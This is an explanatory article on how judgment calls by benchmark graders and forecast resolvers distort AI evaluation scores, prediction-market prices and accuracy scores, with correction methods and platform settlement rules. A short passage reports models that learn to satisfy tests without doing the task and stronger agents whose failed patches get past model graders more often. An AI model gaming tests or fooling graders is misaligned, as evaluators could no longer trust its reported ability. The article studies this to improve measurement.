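# Judgment calls by resolvers and graders as a source of error in AI evaluations

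## What resolvers and graders decide

AI evaluation measures what AI systems can do and how they behave. Much of the public evidence comes from benchmarks and forecasting questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing software bugs. Researchers run a model on the tasks and report the share it got right. A forecasting question is a claim about the future, such as that some model will score above 50% on a given benchmark by December, and people assign probabilities to it before anyone knows the answer. Both produce numbers, such as a model's accuracy of 72% or a forecaster's track record, that depend on many small decisions about whether an answer is correct or an event happened.

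A resolver is the person, panel, company or voting system that decides how a forecasting question turned out. A grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an AI system's output passes, or what score it gets. Each decision is a verdict, and the written rules for reaching it are the criteria. Criteria never cover everything, and discretion is the room they leave for two competent judges to reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

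### The steps that forecasts and benchmarks share

Most benchmarks follow the pattern described in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023). Researchers give a system many instances of a task, score each one (in the simplest case, 1 for right and 0 for wrong) and combine the scores into a few summary figures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, adds that benchmark makers first pick a phenomenon and choose a task and a metric to stand for it, and finally draw a conclusion about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer.

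Forecasts go through the same steps. *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, is about Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. The claim concerns the best score on that date. The criteria define the score as whatever the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, shows on its online dashboard at about 5 p.m. Eastern time. The dashboard is the evidence, and the verdict is one of seven ranges from "less than 40%" to "75% or more". The result then enters each forecaster's record alongside many others.

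When a forecasting question asks about a benchmark score, graders first pass or fail thousands of answers, and a resolver then decides which of the resulting totals counts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey in which 421 people predicted, among other things, the best score by the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. OpenAI had already announced 71.7% for its o3 model. The resolvers declined to count that figure because, by their account, it took the best of five attempts at each problem, and a working engineer cannot run five drafts against the hidden tests and keep whichever passes. The total would have failed the criteria even if all 500 verdicts were right. The survey's final write-up, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, nevertheless lists 71.7% as the standing score for people who answered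 after the o3 announcement.

### Kinds of judge

| Judge | How it reaches a verdict | Where discretion remains |
|---|---|---|
| Named source | The resolver copies a figure or statement from a publication that the criteria name | The publisher chooses which systems, settings and corrections appear |
| Staff member | An employee of the platform or survey compares the evidence with the criteria | Which reports are credible; whether the wording or the evident intention governs |
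| Expert panel | Specialists confer or vote | Who sits on the panel; how much proof they require; what happens when they split |
| Token vote | Holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on the outcome | Each voter's reading of the criteria; who holds the tokens |
| Exact match | A program compares the output with an answer key, the stored list of reference answers | What the key contains; which formats count as equal; how the program finds the final answer in a long reply |
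| Test suite | A program runs software tests on the submitted code | Which behaviour the tests check and which they ignore |
| Rubric applied by a person | A reader awards points from a written list of what a good answer should contain | Whether a point is present; how much partial credit it earns |
| Rubric applied by a model | A language model, the model grader, does the same | As for a person, plus the choice of model and the wording of its instructions |

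Exact matching is the most common grading method. Bean and colleagues found it in 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and 40.7% used nothing else. Model graders appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. The review includes no papers published after 2024.

Exact-match grading takes no judgment at the moment of grading because somebody already made the judgments when writing the key. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) quotes a similarly mechanical rule from the original SWE-bench, which counts a solution if the patch applies and every test passes. People still chose those tests, and two programs that implement "the same" grader can disagree on edge cases. The resolver of the Humanity's Last Exam question only has to read a web page, but the people who maintain the page decide what goes on it. Automating the grading or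 naming a source makes verdicts more consistent, but it also shifts discretion to people whom the forecaster or the reader of the score may never think about.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

Criteria fail to settle a case for different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

A term is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give "harmful" as an example, since the harm could be physical, emotional or reputational. A reply that humiliates a named person but puts nobody in physical danger would fail a safety benchmark if "harmful" covers emotional or reputational harm, and pass if it covers only physical harm. Careful grading can't resolve this until somebody chooses a meaning. Such terms are common. Bean and colleagues classed 47.8% of the definitions they found in benchmark papers as contested,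 and they single out alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", as frequent cases.

A term is vague when it has a single meaning but no sharp boundary, as with "tall". *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025*, a prediction market on a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, adopted survey criteria that contain a vague term. The criteria permit tools and repeated sampling so long as the AI system has no "systematic unfair advantage" over the human comparison group. Most people would agree on what an unfair advantage is, but not on how much computing power it takes to have one. This became a problem almost at once. Binksmith and colleagues listed o3's 24% on FrontierMath as unconfirmed because they had to estimate what the run had cost and compare that with the cost of human experts.

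A question is underspecified when its rules don't cover a case that arises, even if its wording is clear. Benchmark questions often omit whether a model may search the web, use a calculator, or answer by majority vote, which means running it many times and submitting the most frequent answer. The text of the Humanity's Last Exam question contains no rule on tools or voting. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reviewed forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, as of 30 June 2023. The question resolved at 69.6%. Soon afterwards a paper reported 84.3%, nearly fifteen points higher, for GPT-4 with a code interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The result came too late to affect that resolution, but forecasts for later years were still open. One commenter saw nothing in the question on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, to exclude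 such a result. Another, who had helped to collect the human results on MATH, replied that a comment from early 2022 had ruled out calculators, that the human test-takers had worked without them, and that a script can try a thousand candidate answers. This second commenter conceded that the restriction might never have been added to the question text.

A resolution rule can also fail because the thing it refers to has changed or disappeared. The survey had asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in several categories, but in April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework that defined the ratings. The new version tracked chemical and biological risk differently and dropped persuasion. In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that both questions would resolve "AMBIGUOUS", which in forecasting usually means that the resolver annuls the question because no fair verdict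 is possible. The label is slightly misleading here, since nothing in the original wording had two meanings.

### Mistaken verdicts and defensible ones

Some verdicts are mistakes, meaning that anyone who saw the criteria and the evidence together would reverse them. For example, a program rejects "1/2" because the answer key has "0.5", or a resolver copies a figure from the wrong row. Rejecting a good output, as the program does here, is a false fail, and accepting a bad one is a false pass.

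Other verdicts are defensible, but another competent judge could have decided differently. The survey asked for the best score on the original seven tasks of RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills. Epoch AI reports a final figure of 1.13, very close to the median forecast of 1.1, but the figure covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI adds that newer models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. A stricter resolver could have annulled the question. The risk ratings also required a judgment call. After the announcement in May, the chemical and biological question was resolved as "Yes" and only the persuasion question as "N/A". Newer models had come out since the announcement, and Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition of high risk. That is a reasonable way to apply a scale its owner had retired, but annulling the question would also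 have been reasonable.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a panel of language models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. The panel disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios. The experimenters wanted to refine the rules until the disagreement went away. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that the disagreement shows that the principle leaves a moral choice open, and that unanimity might be worse because it would hide that a choice had been made. This argument only partly applies to measurement. Scores have to be comparable between models, so someone must choose one interpretation. If every grader follows their own, the benchmark mostly measures the graders. But choosing one interpretation doesn't make the others errors, so a defensible disagreement calls for something other than correction, either a more precise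 rule or two reported scores.

### Agreement beyond chance

To find out how much discretion a set of criteria leaves, researchers commonly have two graders judge the same outputs and count how often they agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two graders who pass most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the graders agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance.

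Suppose two graders each pass 80 of 100 answers and agree on 80 of them. Then both must pass 70, both must fail 10, and each must pass 10 that the other fails. By chance they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so $p_e$ is 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The graders agreed only 12 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 32. The disagreement is clearer among the failures, since each grader failed 20 answers but only 10 of those were the same.

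Kappa depends heavily on the pass rate. If each grader had passed half the answers, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. If each had passed 95% and they had agreed on 90%, kappa would be slightly below zero, because they would never have failed the same answer. This makes kappa useful when one verdict is rare, as in tests for uncommon misbehaviour, but hard to compare across benchmarks with different pass rates. Published scales label ranges of kappa with words such as "fair" or "substantial", but the cut-offs are conventions.

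Kappa measures only agreement, so two graders who share the same faulty answer key can reach 1.0. A middling value doesn't necessarily mean the graders were careless. Bean and colleagues had specialists in the field review 46 benchmark papers twice, using a written codebook to answer questions about how each paper defined and measured its subject. The mean across 30 questions was 0.524, on a variant of kappa that treats every category as equally likely by chance.

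### Why the error stays hidden

In the worked example, both graders would publish the same score, 80%, although they disagree about one answer in five. The disagreement shows only in the individual verdicts, which researchers seldom publish. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), every benchmark run produces the model's response and score for each item, but researchers routinely discard them after computing the aggregate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, had to use average scores because item-level results are unavailable for many of them.

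The reasons are mostly practical. Cleaning and hosting the data takes work that earns little credit, and conference papers are short. Burnell and colleagues also mention a less innocent motive, the fear that others will find flaws in the system or publish the next analysis first. The work alone no longer seems a sufficient excuse, since OpenEval, the archive that accompanies the 2026 call for item-level releases, already holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

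Readers often cannot tell who or what did the grading. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model were about ten points apart. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still did not know which to cite. They then scored twelve benchmark papers for disclosure, from 0 to 1. The eight papers on agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, averaged 0.38, while the four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. One recurring fault was what they call grader opacity, where a paper describes its grader but does not identify the version.

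The auditors' own scores are also judgment calls, made by a single auditor in one pass. SWE-bench received a zero for not describing the software around the model, but the auditors acknowledge that a second person might have marked that field "not applicable", which would have raised the paper's average. Readers can dispute the score because the auditors released the score sheet and the scoring rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for similar openness from AI developers, including reporting how far graders agreed, which model graded, and whether anyone had checked that model against human graders.

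## How wrong verdicts change a score and a trend

A benchmark can contain many wrong verdicts and still report the right score, provided the false passes and false fails happen to be equal in number. Usually they aren't. The size of the error then depends on three quantities. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are really good, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. The grader's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of good outputs it passes, and its specificity, $c$, is the share of bad outputs it fails. The published score, $q$, adds together the good outputs that passed and the bad ones that slipped through:

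$$q = sp + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.95 and $c$ is 0.80. If a model really solves 30% of the tasks, the grader rightly passes 28.5% of its answers (0.95 × 30%) and wrongly passes another 14% (0.20 × 70%), for a score of 42.5%. A later model that really solves 60% scores 65%, so the published gain is 22.5 points instead of the true 30.

The equation describes a straight line from $1-c$, the score of a model that gets everything wrong (here 20%), to $s$, the score of a perfect model (here 95%). Its slope is $s + c - 1$, which statisticians call Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. As long as J stays fixed and positive, every gain shrinks by the same factor and models keep their ranking, apart from sampling noise.

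The raw score is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true accuracy at which the raw score is correct as $(1-c)/(2-s-c)$, which is 80% in this example. A trend line that rises through that point starts too high and ends too low, so progress looks slower than it was.

The line can be much flatter for real graders. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, had 14 language models grade feedback on 366 buggy student programs. The models passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. With $s$ at 0.96 and $c$ at 0.25, a true rise from 30% to 60% would appear as one from 81.3% to 87.6%.

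### Error rates that change with the model

So far the grader has been equally good at judging both models. Now suppose $c$ falls to 0.65 for the newer model, because its wrong answers are harder to spot, while $p$ stays at 30%. The grader still correctly passes 28.5% of answers, but it wrongly passes another 24.5%, so the score rises from 42.5% to 53% even though the model hasn't improved. Nobody could detect this from the scores, because a real improvement to 44% with an unchanged grader would also have produced 53%.

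There are several reasons to expect such shifts. Capable models tend to make mistakes that look more like right answers. A model that has learned to satisfy tests without doing the task will get more bad outputs past a test suite. Both lower $c$. Strong models can also give correct answers that the answer key lacks or solutions that the test writers didn't anticipate, and marking these wrong lowers $s$. If $s$ drops from 0.95 to 0.85 while true success rises from 80% to 90%, the score falls from 80% to 78.5%. This can distort any trend built on pass/fail verdicts, including the time horizons that the evaluation group METR estimates.

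*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) provides the best measurements. It compared the verdicts of three language models with SWE-bench Verified's own tests on patches, or proposed code changes, from 35 versions of a coding agent working on 250 of the benchmark's problems. False pass rates varied widely between agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 7.5% of one agent's failed patches and 95% of another's. On the same problems, the graders accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. In one comparison, between an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its higher-effort successor, the test score fell by 0.4 points, with an interval of roughly five points either way, while two of the three graders recorded gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. This is close to the invented example in which the score rises but the agent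 does not improve.

Li's results are correlations across public agents, and the reference tests are also sometimes wrong. Another model, GPT-5.5, reviewed a sample of patches that had failed the tests but that most of the graders had accepted. Its verdict differed from the test result on 23.4% of them, so some of the "false passes" were probably good patches. But this rate was about the same for strong and weak agents, so bad tests don't seem to explain why the graders were more lenient with strong ones. A human review of the patches is still to come.

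Whatever makes the stronger agents' failures convincing seems to be in the patches themselves. The graders in the main experiment saw only code, so persuasive messages from the agents don't explain it either. In a separate randomised test, Li also showed them the agent's closing message. The false pass rate changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and no change was distinguishable from zero.

A grader's sensitivity can also change from one agent to another. The retail half of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, checks whether the database ends up in the right state. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 9 points, but with GPT-6 Sol as grader, GPT-4o led by 17.8 points. Claude often called a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbids but the database check ignores. GPT-6 Sol cited that rule in almost a third of its rejections of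 Claude's successful conversations. Since the instructions asked whether the agent had followed the policy, one could fairly argue that the grader was right and the reference too lax. But a developer who only wanted to know which agent completed more requests would have picked the wrong one by relying on the grader.

### Correcting the score

If $s$ and $c$ are known, anyone can undo the distortion by solving the equation for $p$:

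$$\hat p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model graders. In the first example, it converts 42.5% back to (0.425 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 30%.

In practice nobody knows $s$ and $c$. Researchers estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the model have graded, and those estimates have errors of their own. The interval around the corrected score has to include them. With $n$ outputs graded only by the model, and $m_0$ bad and $m_1$ good outputs in the calibration set, the variance is approximately

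$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + p^2\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

With 1,000 graded answers and a calibration set of 100 bad and 100 good ones, the usual 95% interval around the raw score is 42.5% ± 3.1 points, which is narrow but far from the true score. Correcting with known values of $s$ and $c$ gives 30% ± 4.1. Including the uncertainty in $s$ and $c$ widens the interval to ± 8.6, and even unlimited model grading would only narrow it to about ± 7.5.

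If people graded 200 random answers without the model grader, the margin of error would be ± 6.4, so a corrected model grader isn't always worth using. Lee and colleagues checked seven of them on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models answered better, and found that none would beat using the human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to beat them.

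The equation also gives thresholds for safety claims. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) ask how low the observed failure rate must be before a developer can certify that the true rate is below some limit. With the grader from the first example, which catches 80% of real failures and flags 5% of good outputs, a true rate of 5% corresponds to an observed rate of 8.75%. The developer must then subtract a margin for uncertainty, which by their formula lowers the threshold to about 5.3% with 10,000 graded outputs and the same 200 labels. A model that never failed would still have an observed failure rate of 5% on average, so hardly any model could pass until people had labelled more outputs.

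### When the correction fails

The correction divides by J, so a poor grader magnifies every small error in $q$, $s$ or $c$. The correction can also produce a negative share, which is impossible, even when the grader is good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the formula to a model that decides whether pairs of items from different reviewers are similar, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. Whenever the model labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the formula gives a negative share, which the researchers replace with zero.

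Reusing old values of $s$ and $c$ for a new model is more dangerous, because the result looks reasonable. In the earlier example, the new model made no progress but scored 53% because $c$ had fallen to 0.65. Correcting that score with the old value of 0.80 gives 44%, which increases the false gain from 10.5 points to 14. Li found the same problem in practice when comparing 20 pairs of agent versions with each of the three graders. Correcting with the earlier version's error rates raised the average error in the measured difference from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

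Wrong verdicts can even reverse a ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether it led to the right one. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5. But one grader, Mistral Large, passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and only 74.6% of Gemma's, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the grader's error rates on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

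Raw scores can be wrong and still, by luck, give the right gap between two models. On the law questions, Mistral Large gave the two models 72.3% and 69.8%, when the true figures were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both scores were more than double the true ones, but the gap was 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6, so anyone who checked only the gap would have concluded that the grader worked.

### Prediction-powered inference

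Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't require estimating $s$ and $c$ or dividing by J. People label a random sample of the outputs, and researchers subtract the human pass rate on that sample from the model grader's. They then subtract this difference from the grader's pass rate on the remaining outputs. If the grader passes 42.5% of the remaining outputs, and on the labelled sample it passes 43% where people pass 31%, the estimate is 42.5 − 12 = 30.5%. A refined version, PPI++, gives a poor grader less weight and uses only the human labels if the grader is useless.

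Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large random samples PPI++ is always more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect. They also tried both methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using human labels for 10% of the votes, which came to fewer than 50 per pair. The 90% intervals from Rogan–Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information. The PPI++ intervals were much narrower, at 27 to 30 points, but still far too wide to separate models whose true win rates were between 45% and 52%.

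Lee and colleagues point out that this method has a weakness too. It assumes that the average gap between the grader's verdicts and people's is the same in the labelled sample as in the test set, but the gap depends on how many outputs are good. If the labelled sample came from a set where 60% of answers were good, the first example's grader would overshoot by only 5 points there, and the estimate for the weaker model would be 37.5% instead of 30%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 30%, as long as $s$ and $c$ hadn't changed. Li and Fiedler both found that they do change, so people still need to label some of the new model's own outputs with either method.

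Even then, the model grader may save little work. Li simulated audits of 80 tasks comparing two versions of a coding agent. The interval for the difference averaged 14.9 points wide with test results alone, and 14.2 when a model grader was added through PPI++. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the grader has few differences to detect. In biology, Fiedler found that PPI++ did put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8, which fell outside the interval.

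### Forecast prices and accuracy scores

The same equation applies to forecasts, with the resolver in place of the grader. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening, and the resolver has a 5% chance of giving the wrong verdict whether or not it happens. The chance of a "Yes" verdict is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.8%.

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if a question resolves "Yes". *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a wrong verdict pays the wrong side. If verdicts have a 5% chance of being wrong whichever outcome is correct, a trader who knows an event has a 2% chance of happening should pay about 6.8 cents for a $1 contract, ignoring fees and the cost of tying up money. Someone who reads that price as the event's probability will overestimate it by more than a factor of three. The distortion is largest at the extremes: a contract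 on a 98% event should trade near 93.2 cents, while one on a 50% event should still trade at 50 cents.

For rare events, most "Yes" verdicts would be mistakes, since 4.9 of the 6.8 points come from events that never happened. This matters for questions about unlikely but serious outcomes, where the difference between 2% and 7% could change a decision. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a market price combines the chance of the event with expectations about how token holders will rule on it, and that a casual observer can't separate the two.

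The 5% is only an illustration, and the real figure is hard to find. According to *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), traders disputed 2,358 of the markets settled through UMA, or less than 1% of the total. UMA is a system in which token holders vote on disputes. The dispute rate may differ from the error rate, because disputed verdicts can be right and undisputed ones can be wrong. The benchmark *CruxBench* (2026) relies on an automated resolver whose labels matched a hand check 96.9% of the time. If the resolver mislabeled true "Yes" and true "No" outcomes at the same rate, an event with a 2% chance of happening would resolve "Yes" about 5% of the time.

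Real errors probably cluster in questions with loose criteria rather than being evenly spread, so a rare event that everybody would recognise should carry a much smaller premium. A resolver who demands strong proof before ruling "Yes" mostly errs by ruling "No" when the event happened, which could push the price slightly below 2%. Bettors also tend to overpay for long shots (the favourite–longshot bias), so a price of 6.8% on a 2% event doesn't prove that anyone distrusts the resolver.

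Checking the market's record won't settle which explanation is right. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) defines a market as calibrated if contracts that trade at a given price pay out with that frequency. But payouts depend on the resolver's verdicts. If wrong verdicts make 2% events pay out 6.8% of the time, a market that prices them at 6.8% would look perfectly calibrated, and a forecaster who correctly gave them 2% would look overconfident.

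Accuracy scores have the same flaw. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", so lower is better. These are the average scores of three forecasters on many events that each have a true chance of 2%:

| Forecast | Brier score with perfect verdicts | Brier score with 5% wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0657 |
| 6.8% | 0.0219 | 0.0634 |
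| 10% | 0.0260 | 0.0644 |

When every verdict is right, the forecaster who correctly gives 2% gets the best score. When 5% of verdicts are wrong, that forecaster comes last, behind someone whose forecasts were five times too high. The best strategy is then to predict the resolver's verdict, including its likely errors, instead of the event itself.

### What averaging can remove

A bigger benchmark reduces random variation in a score, but it doesn't remove the error that wrong verdicts cause. In the first example, luck moves a score based on 1,000 answers by about 3 points either way, and one based on 100,000 by about 0.3. With more answers, the score still settles at 42.5%, when the true figure is 30%. Similarly, bad verdicts may help a trader with money in thousands of markets about as often as they hurt, but the prices of rare events are still too high.

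Adding graders helps if they make different mistakes. If each of three independent graders passes 20% of bad outputs, a majority vote passes only 10.4%, and with seven graders it passes 3.3%. If they all pass the same bad outputs, the figure stays at 20% however many graders there are. Model graders often make the same mistakes, and AICET's majority vote of 14 models reduced the largest error in the estimated score only from 17.6 to 14.8 points. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 voted against it reduced the error to 2.8 points, because that rule counteracts the graders' known bias toward approving nearly everything. Estimating each grader's error rates from human labels reduced it further, to 1.2 points, but the labels took about 200 hours of work.

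Asking the same grader again is less useful, because it can reproduce the grader's bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model graders and found two, both already in commercial use, that were highly consistent when asked twice but strongly biased by the order in which they saw the two answers.

In Li's τ-bench data, the four graders had biases in opposite directions, and requiring three of them to agree before passing a conversation cut the error in the retail comparison to half a point. In Li's SWE-bench Verified data, the three graders were biased in the same direction, and a majority vote was off by 4.3 points on average, slightly worse than the 3.8 points for a single grader.

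## How forecasting platforms settle questions

A forecaster who wants to predict a resolver's verdict has to know who the resolver is. The platform's administrators resolve questions on Metaculus, the exchange's staff on Kalshi, holders of a cryptocurrency token on Polymarket, and usually the person who wrote the question on Manifold.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a site where people enter probabilities and earn scores for accuracy. Any user can propose a question and moderators help edit it, but only administrators can resolve it. They follow the resolution criteria and normally ignore the background text. Besides "Yes" and "No", they can choose "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Either label cancels the question, and forecasts on it aren't scored. By this distinction, the survey question about OpenAI's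 discontinued persuasion rating belonged under "Annulled".

Metaculus also warns about questions that have no realistic way to resolve "No". If a question asks whether a company has secretly trained a model above a certain size, a leak could prove that it had, but hardly anything could prove that it hadn't. The question would therefore probably either resolve "Yes" or be cancelled. A forecaster could safely enter 99% whatever the real chance, because the forecast would be scored only if the question resolved "Yes".

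Administrators may clarify the criteria while a question is open, but a clarification can hurt people who have already made forecasts based on a different reading. They are therefore most willing to clarify when the question has just opened, when its criteria contradict each other, or when the added detail barely changes the meaning. If a source named in the question disappears, they look for an equivalent unless the question forbids it.

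Users appeal by tagging the administrators in a comment, as there is no separate appeal body. The administrators can re-resolve a question if the verdict was wrong given the information available at the time. Once a question has closed, a complaint about its wording needs stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem earlier. This encourages forecasters to report problems early and makes it harder for the losing side to claim ambiguity after the result.

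Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council for questions that might rank in the top 1% by impact. The council is a person or group with the authority to pick the answer that fits best. This makes cancellation less likely but doesn't make the criteria clearer. Metaculus may also replace a member who is unavailable, so forecasters on a long-running question may be predicting the judgment of someone Metaculus has not yet appointed.

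### Kalshi

Kalshi is a prediction market regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The terms of each contract name a source, such as a sports league or a statistics office. According to Kalshi's help page *Market Outcomes*, the company decides the outcome itself from the terms and that source. This usually takes one to twelve hours. Traders can ask for a market to be settled, but these requests are not binding, according to Shepstone (2026) in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*.

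Kalshi can send hard cases to a three-person Outcome Review Committee. Its January 2025 rulebook required at least two members to be "public directors", board members who are supposed to be independent of the company. The committee has full discretion and 24 hours to decide, and its decision is final. Only Kalshi can start a review, and only before it pays out, so traders have no right of appeal. The same rulebook lets Kalshi replace a source or change a contract's terms after trading has begun if the source has become unreliable, but Kalshi must announce the change on its website.

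If nobody can determine the outcome, Kalshi may pay both sides according to the last traded price. It did this after the February 2026 Super Bowl for a contract on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the halftime show. She danced on stage and seemed to mouth the lyrics, but the contract did not count dancing in the background as performing. Kalshi paid 26 cents to holders of "Yes" and 74 cents to holders of "No". Polymarket, whose criteria relied partly on credible media reports, paid its "Yes" holders the full dollar.

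Kalshi settled the market at its last price of 26 cents, so a trader who had bought "Yes" at 60 cents lost 34 cents. Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes this as essentially a refund, which is too generous because a cancellation would have returned all 60. A last-price settlement is also useless for judging forecasters, because treating 26% as the outcome would only measure how closely they agreed with the market.

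Kalshi sometimes corrects its mistakes. In January 2026 its staff wrongly settled several contracts on how many games American football teams would win. People who had bet on the San Francisco 49ers to win more than 10.5 games got only their stakes back, although the team had won 12. According to Shepstone, Kalshi paid them in full after a journalist's coverage drew over a million views. That error was easy to check, and a trader with a subtler complaint is unlikely to get the same attention.

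### Polymarket

On Polymarket, people trade with cryptocurrency. Polymarket has no fixed resolver for most of its questions, and uses this procedure instead:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by depositing a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone else can dispute the proposal by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the proposal becomes the verdict, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
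3. A first dispute leads to a new proposal and another two-hour wait.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal as well, people submit evidence on the Discord server of UMA, the system that runs the vote, for 24 to 48 hours.
5. Holders of the UMA token vote for about two days.

A disputed question on Polymarket takes four to six days to settle. Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?*, an unofficial handbook, lists the voters' options as "No", "Yes", "Unknown / 50-50" and "Too Early". Voters' tokens determine the weight of their votes, which they keep secret until everyone has committed. Voters in the minority lose some of their tokens to those in the majority.

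The penalty encourages voters to agree with each other, and their agreement is used as a substitute for accuracy. The designers assume that voters who can't coordinate will converge on the truth, because it is the answer each expects the others to pick. Game theorists call such an answer a Schelling point. This works well for a football result because everybody knows who won. When the criteria are vague, there may be no obvious truth to converge on, and voters look for some other signal of how the others will vote.

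The signal often comes from Polymarket itself. After trading has begun, the company may publish a clarification, labelled "Additional context", as long as it doesn't change the question's fundamental intent. Voters are supposed to consider the clarification but don't have to follow it. Shepstone cites an analysis that found no case of UMA voters overturning one, and Alexander (2026), in the forecasting column *Mantic Monday*, reports that they practically always follow the company's view. Polymarket's staff therefore have much of the power over disputed questions that Kalshi's staff hold openly. On Polymarket's separate US platform, staff decide outcomes directly, without a vote.

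Anyone can challenge a proposal before the vote, but doing so means risking $750, which is a lot over a small bet. The vote is final, though the company can still refund the losing side without changing the official verdict. Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA* notes that such interventions have become less common. Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit alleging that the whole process is open to manipulation.

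### Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. Anyone can write a question, and the author usually resolves it. Authors can clarify their criteria in the description or the comments while people are trading, and they can settle a question at a percentage instead of "Yes" or "No". Traders who object can argue with the author or ask the site's moderators to step in.

This arrangement costs little to run, so people can ask about things that no exchange would list, including obscure AI benchmarks. The author also knows what they meant to ask. But the verdict depends on one person's care and memory, sometimes years later, and a trader may know nothing about that person except how they resolved earlier questions.

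### Three ways to end up in a dispute

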